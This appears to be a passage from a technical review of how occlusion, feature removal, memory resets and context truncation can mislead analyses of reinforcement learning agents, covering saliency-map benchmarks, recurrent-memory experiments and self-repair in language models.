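A blur can also mislead an agent. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* made such maps for simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. Some agents mistook the blurred spot for the target, so the map would have marked a location as important because of what the blur had added. The paper therefore used patches from an average frame instead. Blurring is still used, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the method to measure changes inside the network instead of at its output.

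### Testing what the maps show

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Tobias Huber, Benedikt Limmer and Elisabeth André compared five ways of making such maps. They used agents trained on four Atari games and tested the maps on 1,000 frames from each game. They hid each whole frame, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the agent's output should recover quickly. They measured recovery by the area under its curve, where higher is better, and ran the test with the hidden pixels filled with black and again with random values.

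The results depended strongly on what replaced the hidden pixels. For Pac-Man, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 on the agent's value estimate when the hidden pixels were black, while randomly generated maps scored 0.53. When the hidden pixels had random values, the same black-patch maps scored 0.54, below the 0.85 of the random maps. Maps made with grey patches showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.98 when the hidden pixels had random values and about the same as the random maps when they were black. Huber and colleagues found that blurring, much like grey patches, worked better when the hidden pixels had random values and poorly when they were black. They conclude that each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one particular kind of change.

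They also note that black is close to the background colour in most Atari games. A black patch often erases an object and leaves a fairly natural picture, which makes it more like inpainting than like a black square on a photograph. In Breakout, for instance, the agent sees a screen without a ball before each serve.

Another test revealed a weakness in Greydanus and colleagues' blur method that had little to do with the fill. The researchers replaced the weights in the network's last layer, which determine its choice of action, with random numbers. A faithful map should change a great deal, but the method's maps changed little. Using black instead of blur made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all of them, made the maps depend much more on the weights.

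Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues object that altering pixels produces frames the game could not have drawn, so the network may have no well-defined response to them. They instead changed the game's state using ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose internal variables researchers can edit. The game then draws the new frame, with every object intact and no blank or blurred region. They made saliency maps of the changed frames by three methods, including blurring, and tested three claims.

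The first claim was that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, since the maps highlight them. If so, a tunnel should be highlighted wherever it is on the screen. Atrey and colleagues shifted the brick pattern sideways and found that the highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original highlighting. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

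Their other tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies to avoid. The maps highlighted the displayed score, often as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it at similar intervals with a random number. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the agent responded to the score. But the highlighting on the score followed almost the same pattern over time in each case, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from only 0.04 to 0.27.

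When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies nearer to the player or farther away, the correlation between distance and highlighting was between −0.06 and 0.04 for each of the five enemies. This contradicted the impression that the maps also highlighted enemies more when they were close to the player, as if the agent were responding to danger.

These results are strong evidence against reading explanations directly off the maps. They are less direct evidence about artefacts, because the Breakout and enemy tests measured changes in the highlighting rather than in the agent's play. An agent could aim at tunnels on both sides even if the maps highlighted them unevenly. A frame that the game drew correctly can also be unfamiliar to the agent. For example, the score in Amidar never goes down in normal play, and this Breakout agent may never have dug a tunnel in some of the places tested. Editing the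 game state avoids patches and blurs, but the tester still has to check that the new state resembles those in training.

### Features removed from a network defender

The same difficulties arise when the input is a list of features. Foley and colleagues removed three kinds of information from the input of agents that defend a simulated company network. The score consists of penalties. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for every ordinary computer and 1 point for every server on which the attacker has administrator access. It loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the most important server, which keeps the company's manufacturing plant running.

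Against an attacker that explores the network broadly, one defender's average score was −17.71 in normal play, −44.70 without the information about which computers the attacker had scanned, and −781.23 without the information about the attacker's access. A loss that large means the attacker repeatedly disrupted the most important server.

Foley and colleagues do not state which values replaced the missing bits, and the interpretation depends on this. If the replacement was zero, and zero is the code for no access, a computer that the attacker has scanned and taken over looks like one that the attacker has only scanned. The defender receives an ordinary but false input, so it has no reason to clean the computer, and the attacker can continue. In that case the drop shows that the defender uses the content of the bits, and also that a false all-clear does a lot of damage. If the replacement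 was instead a code that never occurs in training, an unknown share of the drop could be an off-distribution artefact.

In both cases, the drop does not measure how much the task requires the removed information. A defender trained without seeing the attacker's access might learn to clean computers at regular intervals as a precaution, and might lose far less than 781 points. The study did not train such a defender. The closest comparison is with three defenders that had full information but had trained against a different attacker. They averaged between −145 and −270 against this one. The defender with its access information removed did much worse, which suggests that the lack of information was not the only cause. The comparison is loose, however, because the other three could still see where the attacker was.

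How the input encodes information may also matter. Of two defenders trained against the other attacker, one received four bits for each computer and the other received two numbers, for activity and compromise. The first defender did worst without the access information, and the second did worst without the scan information. The two may have learned different strategies, but the replacement values may also have meant different things in the two encodings.

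Both of these defenders also received a bit recording whether their last action had succeeded. Removing it roughly doubled the first defender's losses, to −30.42, and tripled the second's, to −40.6. If the bit was replaced with 0, and 0 meant failure, the defenders' input showed every action as having failed.

### When the unfamiliar input is the point

Mittag and colleagues zero features deliberately to create off-distribution inputs. Their benchmark compares methods of detecting that an agent has left the conditions it trained in. In one test, they altered recorded flights of the spacecraft from step 166 onwards, setting each of the eight features to zero with probability 0.8σ, where σ is a severity between 0 and 1. At σ = 0.5, each feature has a 40% chance of becoming zero, so fewer than 2% of those steps are unaltered. The researchers describe the altered inputs as strongly out of distribution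 because the policy has rarely encountered such combinations.

The best of their eight detectors tracked statistics over a short stretch of the flight. It scored 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, meaning it almost always rated an altered step as more anomalous than an unaltered step from the same point in a flight. In another test, the researchers shuffled the recorded values of some of the numbers across time, so that each value had really occurred but no longer fitted the others. The best detector scored 0.999 on this test, which bears on the dispute over whether a replacement must match the rest of the situation. Alterations were harder to detect when the researchers substituted readings from up to ten steps earlier, each of which was a combination of values that had actually occurred together.

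These scores show that the altered inputs are unusual, but not how the agent would react to them. The researchers altered the recordings after the flights, so the agent never acted on the zeros.

One argument for plain occlusion is that such inputs do occur. Cameras break, lenses get dirty and data links drop out, and Mittag and colleagues intend their zeros to imitate failures of this kind. The network's response to a black frame is also a real property of the function it computes, whatever causes it. The T-maze agent waits forever if its cue reads 0, and anyone planning to use it where the cue might fail would want to know that. Some designers prepare agents for such failures. *MaskVLA* (2026), for example, blanks a robot's main camera at random during training.

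This defence is sound when the tester wants to know what the agent will do if this input fails in this way, because the agent's response to a strange input is then what the tester wants to measure. The fill has to match the expected failure, since a broken camera might send black frames, static or the same picture over and over, and an agent may cope with one of these and not another. A drop in performance under occlusion does not settle whether the agent uses the content of the camera image in normal operation.

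Huang and colleagues point out that completing a task without an input proves that the input was unnecessary, whereas a failure may only reflect sensitivity to the corrupted image. They therefore base their argument on the 66.6% of tasks that their robot completed with the scene camera black. With the wrist camera black, it completed 0.2%. That result is enough for an operator to conclude that losing the wrist camera would stop this robot, but a researcher cannot tell from it how much of the failure comes from losing the close-up view and how much from the black image itself.

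## Shortened histories and reset hidden states

A hidden state of zeros is a specific input, like a black patch or a zeroed feature. Most recurrent agents start every episode with this state, but it is off-distribution when it appears late in an episode.

### A blank memory at step 300

A robot might start each training episode with its arm at rest and its hidden state at zero. By step 300, the arm is holding a cup above a shelf and the hidden state reflects hundreds of observations. If a tester zeroes the hidden state at that step, the network receives zeros while the cup is raised, a combination that never occurred in training even though each part did.

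The network may respond to the zeros as it learned to at the start of an episode. The reset then falsely indicates that nothing has happened yet, and the robot might open its gripper to pick up a cup it is already holding. Alternatively, training may never have shaped the network's response to this pair, so the action is an arbitrary result of the weights. In both cases, the success rate can fall even if the robot needed no information from the first 299 steps.

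Common training methods never pair a late observation with a blank memory. For example, *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) describes training one of its robot policies on short segments of consecutive steps. The final hidden state of one segment becomes the starting state of the next, and the memory returns to zero only when a new episode begins. The policy therefore trains on many late observations, always with memory carried over from earlier steps.

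OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports an early example of a mid-episode reset. The physics of the simulated hand and cube varied between trials, so the policy had to adapt in each one. It gradually got faster at flipping the cube during a trial, as the researchers had predicted for a policy that learns through its hidden state. When they reset the hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips, the time per flip rose sharply.

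This is consistent with the policy losing what it had learned about the hand and cube. But the reset did not recreate the start of a trial because, as the researchers point out, the hand had already moved the cube into a better position. The policy had a blank memory and a well-placed cube, a combination that would be rare at the start of a trial and may have caused some of the delay.

### How far a restarted network recovers

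Some agents do train on late observations with a blank memory. Many agents learn from replay, saving stretches of past play and later training on randomly chosen ones. Most stretches begin in the middle of an episode, so the designer has to choose the network's starting hidden state. The simplest choice is all zeros. Another is to save the agent's hidden states along with its observations and start from the saved state.

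Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, compared these choices while developing R2D2, an agent that plays Atari games and first-person 3D tasks. Zeros create the mismatch described above. Stored states have a different fault, which is that an older version of the network produced them and its weights have changed since. To see how much the starting state mattered, the researchers measured its effect on the network's estimates of future reward:

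ΔQᵢ = ‖q(ĥₜ₊ᵢ; θ̂) − q(hₜ₊ᵢ; θ̂)‖₂ / |max q(ĥₜ₊ⱼ; θ̂)|

The stretch starts at t, and i counts steps from there. The hidden state h was saved during play, while ĥ is the state the current network reaches when it starts from zeros or a stored state and runs through the stretch. The function q uses the current weights θ̂ to turn a hidden state into a list of value estimates, one per action. The numerator is the square root of the summed squared differences between the lists for h and ĥ. The denominator is the largest estimate for any action at any step j of the stretch, which makes ΔQ comparable across tasks. For example, if there are two actions whose estimates differ by 3 and 4 between the lists, and the largest estimate is 50, ΔQ is 5/50, or 0.1.

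The researchers compared ΔQ at the beginning and end of 80-step stretches on several of the 3D tasks. Starting from zeros gave much larger discrepancies at the beginning than starting from stored states. The discrepancy had shrunk considerably by the end but was still larger than with a stored start. The researchers also tried a "burn-in", in which the network runs over some preceding observations before it starts to learn from the stretch. This reduced the early discrepancy and improved the agent's scores. They suggest that without burn-in, the very inaccurate estimates just after a zero start cause harmful weight changes.

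A memory that holds information for a long time also takes a long time to recover from a reset, as a simple linear example shows. Suppose that the state is hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + oₜ, with λ between 0 and 1. If a tester zeroes the state when its value is h, then n steps later it differs from the undisturbed state by λⁿh. With λ = 0.9, 43% of the gap remains after 8 steps and almost none after 80. With λ = 0.99, 92% remains after 8 steps and 45% after 80.

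In this linear memory, λⁿh is also what the observations before the reset would have contributed to the current state, so removing their contribution is the same change as giving the network an unusual value. ΔQ likewise mixes the effect of missing history with the effect of an unfamiliar state. Its decline over 80 steps could mean that the state became more typical, or that the network saw the missing information again. ΔQ also counts shifts that raise every action's value equally, which don't change the choice of action.

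### Rebuilding the memory from recent observations

When a tester rebuilds the hidden state from the last k observations at every decision, nothing older than k steps can influence the action. But from step k onwards, every decision also depends on a hidden state that started from zeros mid-episode.

Kapturowski and colleagues did this with two kinds of agent, one trained from stored states and the other from zeros. They used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and a 3D water-maze task in which memory matters more. They reduced k step by step from the full history to zero, and recorded the score, the change in the highest value estimate and how often the agent still preferred the same action.

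Both agents got worse as the history became shorter, but the agent trained from stored states declined much faster. With its full history, it did better than the agent trained from zeros in the water maze, but not in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers conclude that training from zeros limits an agent's ability to learn to use its memory.

The faster decline could also reflect less tolerance of resets. An agent trained from zeroed hidden states has practised acting on late observations with a nearly blank memory, as the test requires. The test is off-distribution for the agent trained from stored states.

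Two T-maze agents illustrate the difference. Both turn the correct way every time when they remember the cue. One was trained partly on episode segments that began after the cue had gone, with a blank memory, so it learned to guess in that situation. The other never encountered a blank memory at the junction during training, and it waits there forever when its memory is wiped. Wiping the memory lowers the first agent's success from 100% to 50% and the second agent's from 100% to 0%. The second agent's drop is twice as large, although both rely on the cue equally when they have it.

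The training method can also change how much an agent learns to rely on memory. If many training stretches start after the cue has gone, the agent gets fewer chances to learn what the cue is for. In the water maze, the agent trained from stored states scored higher with full history, which is good evidence that it made better use of its memory. Its faster decline probably reflects both greater reliance on memory and lower tolerance. In Ms. Pac-Man it had no such advantage, so its faster decline may come from lower tolerance alone, or from reliance on history that did not improve the score.

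*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to much longer histories. Its simulated agents had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house, knowing only the goal's location and their own position and heading. They could not see walls and had to infer collisions from their own movement. With full memory, they reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. With k = 1 they almost never did, and performance kept improving until k was about 1,000 steps, over which an agent travels 89 metres on average. The researchers conclude that the agents use information from hundreds of steps earlier.

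The near-total failure at k = 1 is weak evidence for this, because the agents were not trained to act on a single observation. The point where the curve levels off also needs careful interpretation. Until step k, the window covers the whole episode so far, so rebuilding changes nothing. As k grows, more episodes end before the test has any effect. The curve must therefore level off by the time k reaches the length of the longest episodes, here 2,000 steps, regardless of what the agent remembers.

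Wijmans and colleagues provide better evidence by training agents with a fixed memory limit. Even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest they could train with, the agents did worse than agents with unlimited memory. Unfamiliar hidden states cannot explain this, because the limited agents had encountered the hidden states that the limit produces throughout training, but the limit may have made learning harder.

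Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested rebuilt memories on tasks where the necessary history is known exactly. In Copy-k, the agent must output what it observed k steps ago. They also tested a noisy version of pole balancing that hides part of the state. They first estimated how far back a small network looks using temporal range, the average age of past observations weighted by how strongly small changes in them affect the output. They then rebuilt the memory of a larger network from a window slightly longer than this range, and from one about half as long. Scores run from 0 to 1.

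| Task | Continuous memory | Longer window | Shorter window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-3 | 0.934 | 0.970 (14 observations) | 0.838 (7 observations) |
| Copy-10 | 0.561 | 0.979 (18 observations) | 0.052 (9 observations) |
| Noisy pole balancing | 0.474 | 0.953 (14 observations) | 0.637 (7 observations) |

In Copy-10, the score collapses with nine observations because they cannot include the one from ten steps ago. In Copy-3, seven observations do include the required one, so lost information cannot explain why the score is 0.13 lower than with fourteen. The more likely cause is that seven steps were too few for the network to move from a hidden state of zeros to the kind of state it normally has.

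The longer windows also beat continuous memory, by a wide margin in two of the tasks. Continuous memory contains at least as much history, so extra information can't explain the difference. The hidden state may accumulate clutter over a long episode, which resetting removes. But the figures for continuous memory come from the end of training, when agents normally take some random actions to explore, which could have lowered those figures.

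The effect of truncation also varied between networks. In ordinary pole balancing, where the current observation is nearly enough, the researchers tried windows of 1 to 64 observations on four types of recurrent network. The GRU got the top score at every length. The LSTM got the top score with a single observation but averaged only 0.744 over all lengths, so it did worse with some longer windows. A longer window contains everything in a shorter one, so lost information cannot explain this drop either.

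### Periodic resets

With a reset every L steps, the available history varies from nothing just after a reset to almost L steps just before the next one. The resets also subject the network to repeated sudden changes, possibly in the middle of a movement.

*DRAM* (Zhao, Shan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a reset doing more damage than lost information could explain. DRAM is a memory module that attaches to an existing robot policy, the host. Each camera frame updates a fixed-size memory, from which the policy reads information about earlier frames. The researchers trained the module together with the part of the host that generates actions, and kept the host's vision and language network fixed. In normal use, the memory resets only between episodes.

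They tested shorter reset intervals on LIBERO-10, a set of ten relatively long simulated manipulation tasks, running 30 episodes per task at each interval. The trained weights stayed the same.

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Memory kept for the whole episode | 99.0% |
| Reset every 256 frames | 91.3% |
| Reset every 8, 32 or 128 frames | About 73–76% |
| Host policy without DRAM | 96.0% |

A policy with no memory can succeed 96.0% of the time, so losing the memory's information should lower success by about 3 points. Resets at the three shorter intervals lower it by 23 to 26 points, leaving a drop of at least 20 points that lost information does not explain. This baseline check assumes that the host is a fair stand-in for the same policy trained without memory, but even if a fairer baseline scored several points lower, most of the drop would remain unexplained. The same pattern appears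 in *MemJev*, where rebuilding the robot's memory from eight frames lowered success below that of a model trained without memory.

The size of the drop is surprising given DRAM's design. The module multiplies the memory by a query and adds the result to the policy's other internal numbers, so a memory of all zeros adds nothing from the past, and one might expect the policy to behave like the host. The part of the policy that generates actions had trained with a filled memory at nearly every step, so it had probably come to depend on those additions and lost some of the host's ability to act without them.

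Success was also about the same at 8, 32 and 128 frames. With 300 episodes per interval, a success rate near 75% is uncertain by about 2.5 points, so the differences between these three intervals could easily be chance. Success should rise with the interval if missing history were the main problem, because the memory would cover up to 128 frames instead of 8, or if each reset did a fixed amount of damage, because there would be 16 times fewer resets. One possible explanation is that a few of the ten tasks nearly always fail after any mid-episode reset, while the rest are barely affected. Success rates for each task would show whether this is right.

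Zhao and colleagues warn against inferring a precise memory horizon from the results, because each reset also changes the memory states that the policy encounters later in the episode. They describe the test as a measure of sensitivity to interruptions. The improvement at 256 frames therefore does not establish that the policy needs a memory of between 128 and 256 frames. Some of the improvement may also come from episodes that end before frame 256, which undergo no reset at that interval.

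### Shortened context windows

Agents that store a list of past inputs have no hidden state to blank, but shortening the list can still produce an unfamiliar input.

A frame stack has a fixed number of slots, so a tester who removes past frames must put something in their place. Copies of the current frame remove the history but also show a world in which nothing is moving. In Pong, for example, four identical frames show a motionless ball. If the tester uses black frames instead, the ball appears from nowhere.

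A transformer can usually run on a shorter list of observations. Suppose it trained with a window of up to 64 observations. At step 300 the window covers steps 237 to 300, and the tester cuts it to the last eight. In training, a list of eight observations occurred only at step 8, so a list that short with an observation from step 300 is a combination that never occurred in training, much like a blank hidden state at step 300.

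The cut can also shift positions. Some transformers represent the order of their inputs by numbering the places in the list. In these, the cut moves the current observation from place 64 to place 8, which it occupied in training only at the eighth step of an episode. If the designer instead numbers observations by their time in the episode, the remaining ones keep the numbers 293 to 300, but the lower numbers that always accompanied them in training are missing. Many recent transformers represent only the distance between inputs, so removing the oldest entries does not shift the rest, though the list is still unusually short.

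Adding memory to a transformer raises the same problem. Zhao and colleagues recommend that entries carrying history not disturb the host transformer's positions, so in one version of DRAM they gave these entries a reserved position number and kept the original numbers for the host's own entries.

Even with the right positions, shortening the list makes each remaining entry count more. Attention gives every entry a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the deleted entries had a combined weight of w, each remaining weight is multiplied by 1/(1 − w). Deleting entries that held 60% of the weight therefore makes every remaining entry count 2.5 times as much. The resulting internal values may lie outside the range seen in training, even if the deleted entries contained nothing useful.

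Truncation can also remove too little. To save time, many systems store the internal numbers they computed for earlier inputs instead of recomputing them. The stored numbers for step 293 contain information from the steps before it. If the tester deletes the older entries but keeps the stored numbers for the last eight steps, the agent still has access to some of the older history. Recomputing everything from the last eight observations prevents this.

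### One corrupted frame in a recurrent agent

An unusual input can alter a recurrent agent's hidden state long after the input has gone. In the T-maze, the cue reading is always 0 in the corridor. Suppose that after a left cue, the reading is −0.7 by mistake in one corridor frame. The hidden state falls from +1 to +0.3 and stays there, and at the junction the agent waits until time runs out. The true reading of that frame is the same in every episode, so replacing it removed no information.

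The noisy-frame experiment that Wang and colleagues ran produced effects of this kind in trained agents. They had wondered whether value smearing might make agents robust, since each frame would then matter only a little. To test this, they measured how the noise changed the relative values of the actions:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) over all actions a′

Subtracting the average removes any shift that affects all actions equally, which is a flaw in ΔQ and in Greydanus and colleagues' saliency score.

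The agents were not robust. In pole balancing, a single noisy frame could still change the LRU network's preferred action 100 steps later. The researchers saw similar lasting effects with other training algorithms and other types of memory, but they illustrate these effects with example episodes, so it is unclear how common the effects are. The agents also did not act on the altered observations. If they had, they might have corrected some of their errors or made them worse.

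A noisy frame might disrupt the agent because the part of the network that processes images produces nonsense, or because the memory handles an unusual sequence badly. To isolate the memory, the researchers shuffled the first few frames of an episode, so each frame was ordinary and only the order was new. This also changed later values and actions, even in a transformer, which carries no hidden state. An input history can therefore be off-distribution even when every frame in it is normal.

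These results affect how to interpret single-frame occlusion tests, many of which cover part of a frame and record how much the output changes at that step. In a recurrent agent, this measurement misses the altered frame's later effects through memory. A region may seem unimportant because covering it changes a decision 50 steps later but not the current action. Measuring the later change would reveal this, but that change combines the effect of losing the covered information with the effect of the patch itself on memory.

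The trace that the patch leaves in memory may well account for the larger part of the effect. At 50 frames a second, consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so covering one removes very little information unless something brief, such as a flashed cue, happened in that frame. If covering one ordinary frame still affects the agent seconds later, the cause is more likely to be what the patch added to the memory than the information it hid.

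A tester can separate these effects by controlling what enters the memory. To measure only the immediate effect, the tester has the agent compute its current action from the covered frame, f(õₜ, hₜ₋₁), but carry forward the state the original frame would have produced, f(oₜ, hₜ₋₁). To measure the later effect of losing the frame without letting the patch into the memory, the tester skips the memory update for that step and carries hₜ₋₁ forward. If covering the frame changes later actions much more than skipping it does, the difference is probably an artefact of the patch. In the T-maze, skipping the faulty corridor frame leaves the hidden state at +1, and the agent turns correctly.

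Skipping an update can itself be off-distribution for a network that uses its memory to keep track of time. The robot policy in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* receives the time since the last update as an extra input, so a tester who skips an update could give it the correct, longer gap. Most recurrent agents lack this input, so a skipped frame leaves their memory one step behind.

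Covering the same region in every frame fills the memory with traces of the patch, and by the end of the episode the hidden state may be far from any that training produced. The agent could fail at a late step because the region is hidden at that moment, because it never saw the region earlier, or because hundreds of patched frames have distorted its memory. Giving the agent a clean memory just before the late step, while keeping the current frame covered, would show how much of the failure comes from the current view alone.

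## Redundancy and compensation when information is removed

An agent's score can stay the same after information is removed, even if the agent normally uses that information. A tester who then concludes that the information was unused is mistaken. The opposite mistake is to attribute an effect to the loss of information when the method of removal caused it.

Sometimes the removed information also reaches the agent by another route, which is called redundancy. Sometimes other parts of the network make up for the missing part while computing the same action, which researchers call self-repair. The agent may also change its behaviour, for instance by going back to look at a cue again or by relying on its position or on a trace it left in its surroundings.

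### An agent that follows the wall

A T-maze agent can store the cue in both its hidden state and its position. As before, its hidden state h becomes +1 after a left cue and −1 after a right cue. The agent also walks along the wall on the cue's side, and its position p is +1 at the left wall, −1 at the right wall and 0 in the middle of the corridor. At the junction it turns left if h + p is positive and right if it is negative. If the sum is 0, it picks a side at random.

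A tester can remove the agent's memory by zeroing h at the junction, and can remove the information in its position by moving it to the middle of the corridor.

| Removed | h + p after a left cue | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 100% | – |
| Memory | 1 | 100% | 0 points |
| Position | 1 | 100% | 0 points |
| Both | 0 | 50% | 50 points |

Judging by the single removals, neither the memory nor the position matters, yet the agent can only guess without both. The interaction term measures this difference. If c is the number of points a removal costs, then

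I = c(memory and position) − c(memory) − c(position)

Here I is 50 − 0 − 0 = 50. A positive value means removing both lowers performance by more than the sum of the two separate drops, as happens when each can stand in for the other. A value of 0 means removing both lowers performance by exactly that sum.

The term I is negative when the agent needs both pieces of information together. Suppose a sign at the junction shows whether to turn towards the cue's side or away from it. Removing either the sign or the memory of the cue lowers the score by 50 points, and removing both also lowers it by 50, so I is −50. A negative value can also arise because scores can't fall below a minimum. If two removals each lower the score by 80 points, removing both can't lower it by more than 100, so I is at most −60 whatever the agent does.

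Joint removals also take the agent further from the conditions it was trained on. With only its memory zeroed, the wall-following agent still has an ordinary position signal, but with both removed it has no ordinary signal about the cue. Suppose its network waits whenever h + p lies between −0.5 and 0.5, instead of guessing. Each single removal still leaves the score unchanged, but the joint removal now lowers it by 100 points, and I rises to 100. An agent that never saw the cue could score 50, so lost information explains at most half of that interaction. A joint removal therefore needs the baseline check at least as much as a single one does.

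The number of joint removals also grows quickly. With n things to remove, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in total. The air-hockey agent's 19 input numbers give 171 pairs and 524,287 combinations, each of which needs many test episodes. Testing only pairs can miss redundancy. If a sign at the junction also repeats the cue and the agent adds it to h + p, then any one of the three signals is enough. Removing one or two of them doesn't lower the score, but removing all three lowers it by 50. In practice, testers have to guess which signals carry the same information and remove those together.

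### Memory held in position and surroundings

Real agents do store cues in their position. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, note that a robot can solve the ordinary T-maze without any memory by approaching the cue and then following the nearest wall. They therefore used a harder maze with two junctions and four possible destinations, where two green signals in the first corridor, each on the left or right, indicate the correct turns. They trained simulated robots by artificial evolution, which repeatedly copies a network with random changes and keeps the better performers.

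The best memoryless robot reached the correct destination in 71.7% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing among the four destinations. It moved to a different part of the corridor depending on the signals, and its position there affected which way it turned and where it ended up in the next corridor. A small network could predict the robot's destination with 84% accuracy from its position and heading 40 centimetres before the first junction.

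Robots with memory did better. The best robot whose internal neurons each kept a trace of their own past activity succeeded in 92.8% of trials, and the best one whose internal neurons also fed into each other succeeded in 96.3%. To test whether these robots remembered the signals, Carvalho and Nolfi moved them mid-trial to a position and heading that normally led to a different destination. The memoryless robot and the robot with only activity traces went to the new destination in 98% of cases. The traces therefore seem to have had little influence on which destination the robot chose, although they helped it approach the signals from a consistent position and cope with noise.

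The fully recurrent robot still reached its original destination in 60% of cases after the researchers moved it, so both its memory and its position carried information about where to go. This rate fell to 20% if they held it in place for one second after the move, and to zero if they held it for three seconds. Its memory had probably faded by then, or had come to match the new position.

If a tester had reset this robot's memory in the corridor instead of moving it, the robot might still have found its way using its position, and the reset might have seemed harmless. Moving the robot is more informative because its memory and position then point to different destinations. The memoryless robot often occupies the new position in other trials, so that position is an ordinary input for it. The recurrent robot rarely remembers one destination while in a position that leads to another, so some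 of its failures may be artefacts. Each result comes from the single best robot of its type.

An agent can also store information in its surroundings. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes agents that remember something by changing what they will later perceive. With enough of this external memory, a policy with no internal memory can act optimally in a partially observable task. Resetting the network's hidden state would not erase the external memory.

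Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, looked for this effect in agents whose designers had not planned for it. The agents had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid while seeing only their own cell and the eight around it, and had no recurrent memory. When the shortest path was visible on the ground, a simple agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path. In another experiment, the agent left a fading trail as it moved. It received no extra reward for making or following the trail, but with 256 weights per action it did at least as well as a larger agent without a trail.

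This is only suggestive evidence that the agents used the trail as a memory. Martin and colleagues measure memory by the number of weights a network needs, not by what it retains during an episode. The visible shortest path gave the agents directions rather than a record of where they had been. The trail did record the agent's past, but the result was statistically clear at only one network size.

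The simplest way for an agent to compensate for lost information is to look again. Suppose the cue in a T-maze stays lit in the first cell, and the agent walks back to it whenever its hidden state is 0 at the junction. If a tester wipes its memory there, the agent still turns correctly every time, but walking back and forth along a 10-cell corridor adds about 20 steps to the episode. Counting only correct turns would not detect this detour, but measuring episode length would, as would comparing the agent's action at the junction with and without the removal. An agent's own movement can also bring information back, as in Na and colleagues' cube task, where the arm's motion soon reveals its target.

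### Self-repair inside the network

A network can also compensate while computing a single output. The most detailed evidence comes from language models. Each layer of these models adds to a shared running total, which the last step converts into a score, or logit, for every possible next word.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred word. Then they replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output from other prompts, and measured the later layers' contributions again. If the later layers had not changed, the logit would have fallen by about as much as the replaced layer's output had contributed.

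For most layers and prompts, the preferred word's logit fell by less than the removed layer had contributed. In the examples shown, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower this logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also quite predictable from the removed layer's contribution. At layer 23, a linear fit explained 92% of the variation in compensation.

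One earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might train it to work without them. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that still work when parts fail.

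They also describe what they call erasure, which looks like self-repair from the output alone. Suppose one part of a network adds x to the output and a later part adds f. In erasure, f is always −x, so the output is 0 with or without x. In self-repair, f is 0 while x is intact and takes x's usual value when x is missing. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but x normally supplies the output only in self-repair. A tester can distinguish the two by measuring f before removing anything.

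Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and its replacement contributes nothing, but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. On average it was incomplete, and it varied greatly from word to word. In some cases it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

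Part of this repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides its running total by a number S that is proportional to the total's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, although no other part of the network responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

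The size of this effect depends on the replacement. For one head, on the words where it contributed most, S fell in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, in 99% when it was replaced with the head's average output, and in every case when it was set to zero. Only the rescaling came after another head, yet zeroing that head sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models were repairing themselves deliberately, but they now warn that many reported cases may simply result from pushing a network off its normal distribution.

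They also found individual neurons that counteract earlier parts of the network. If a head adds x to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.7x in response, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

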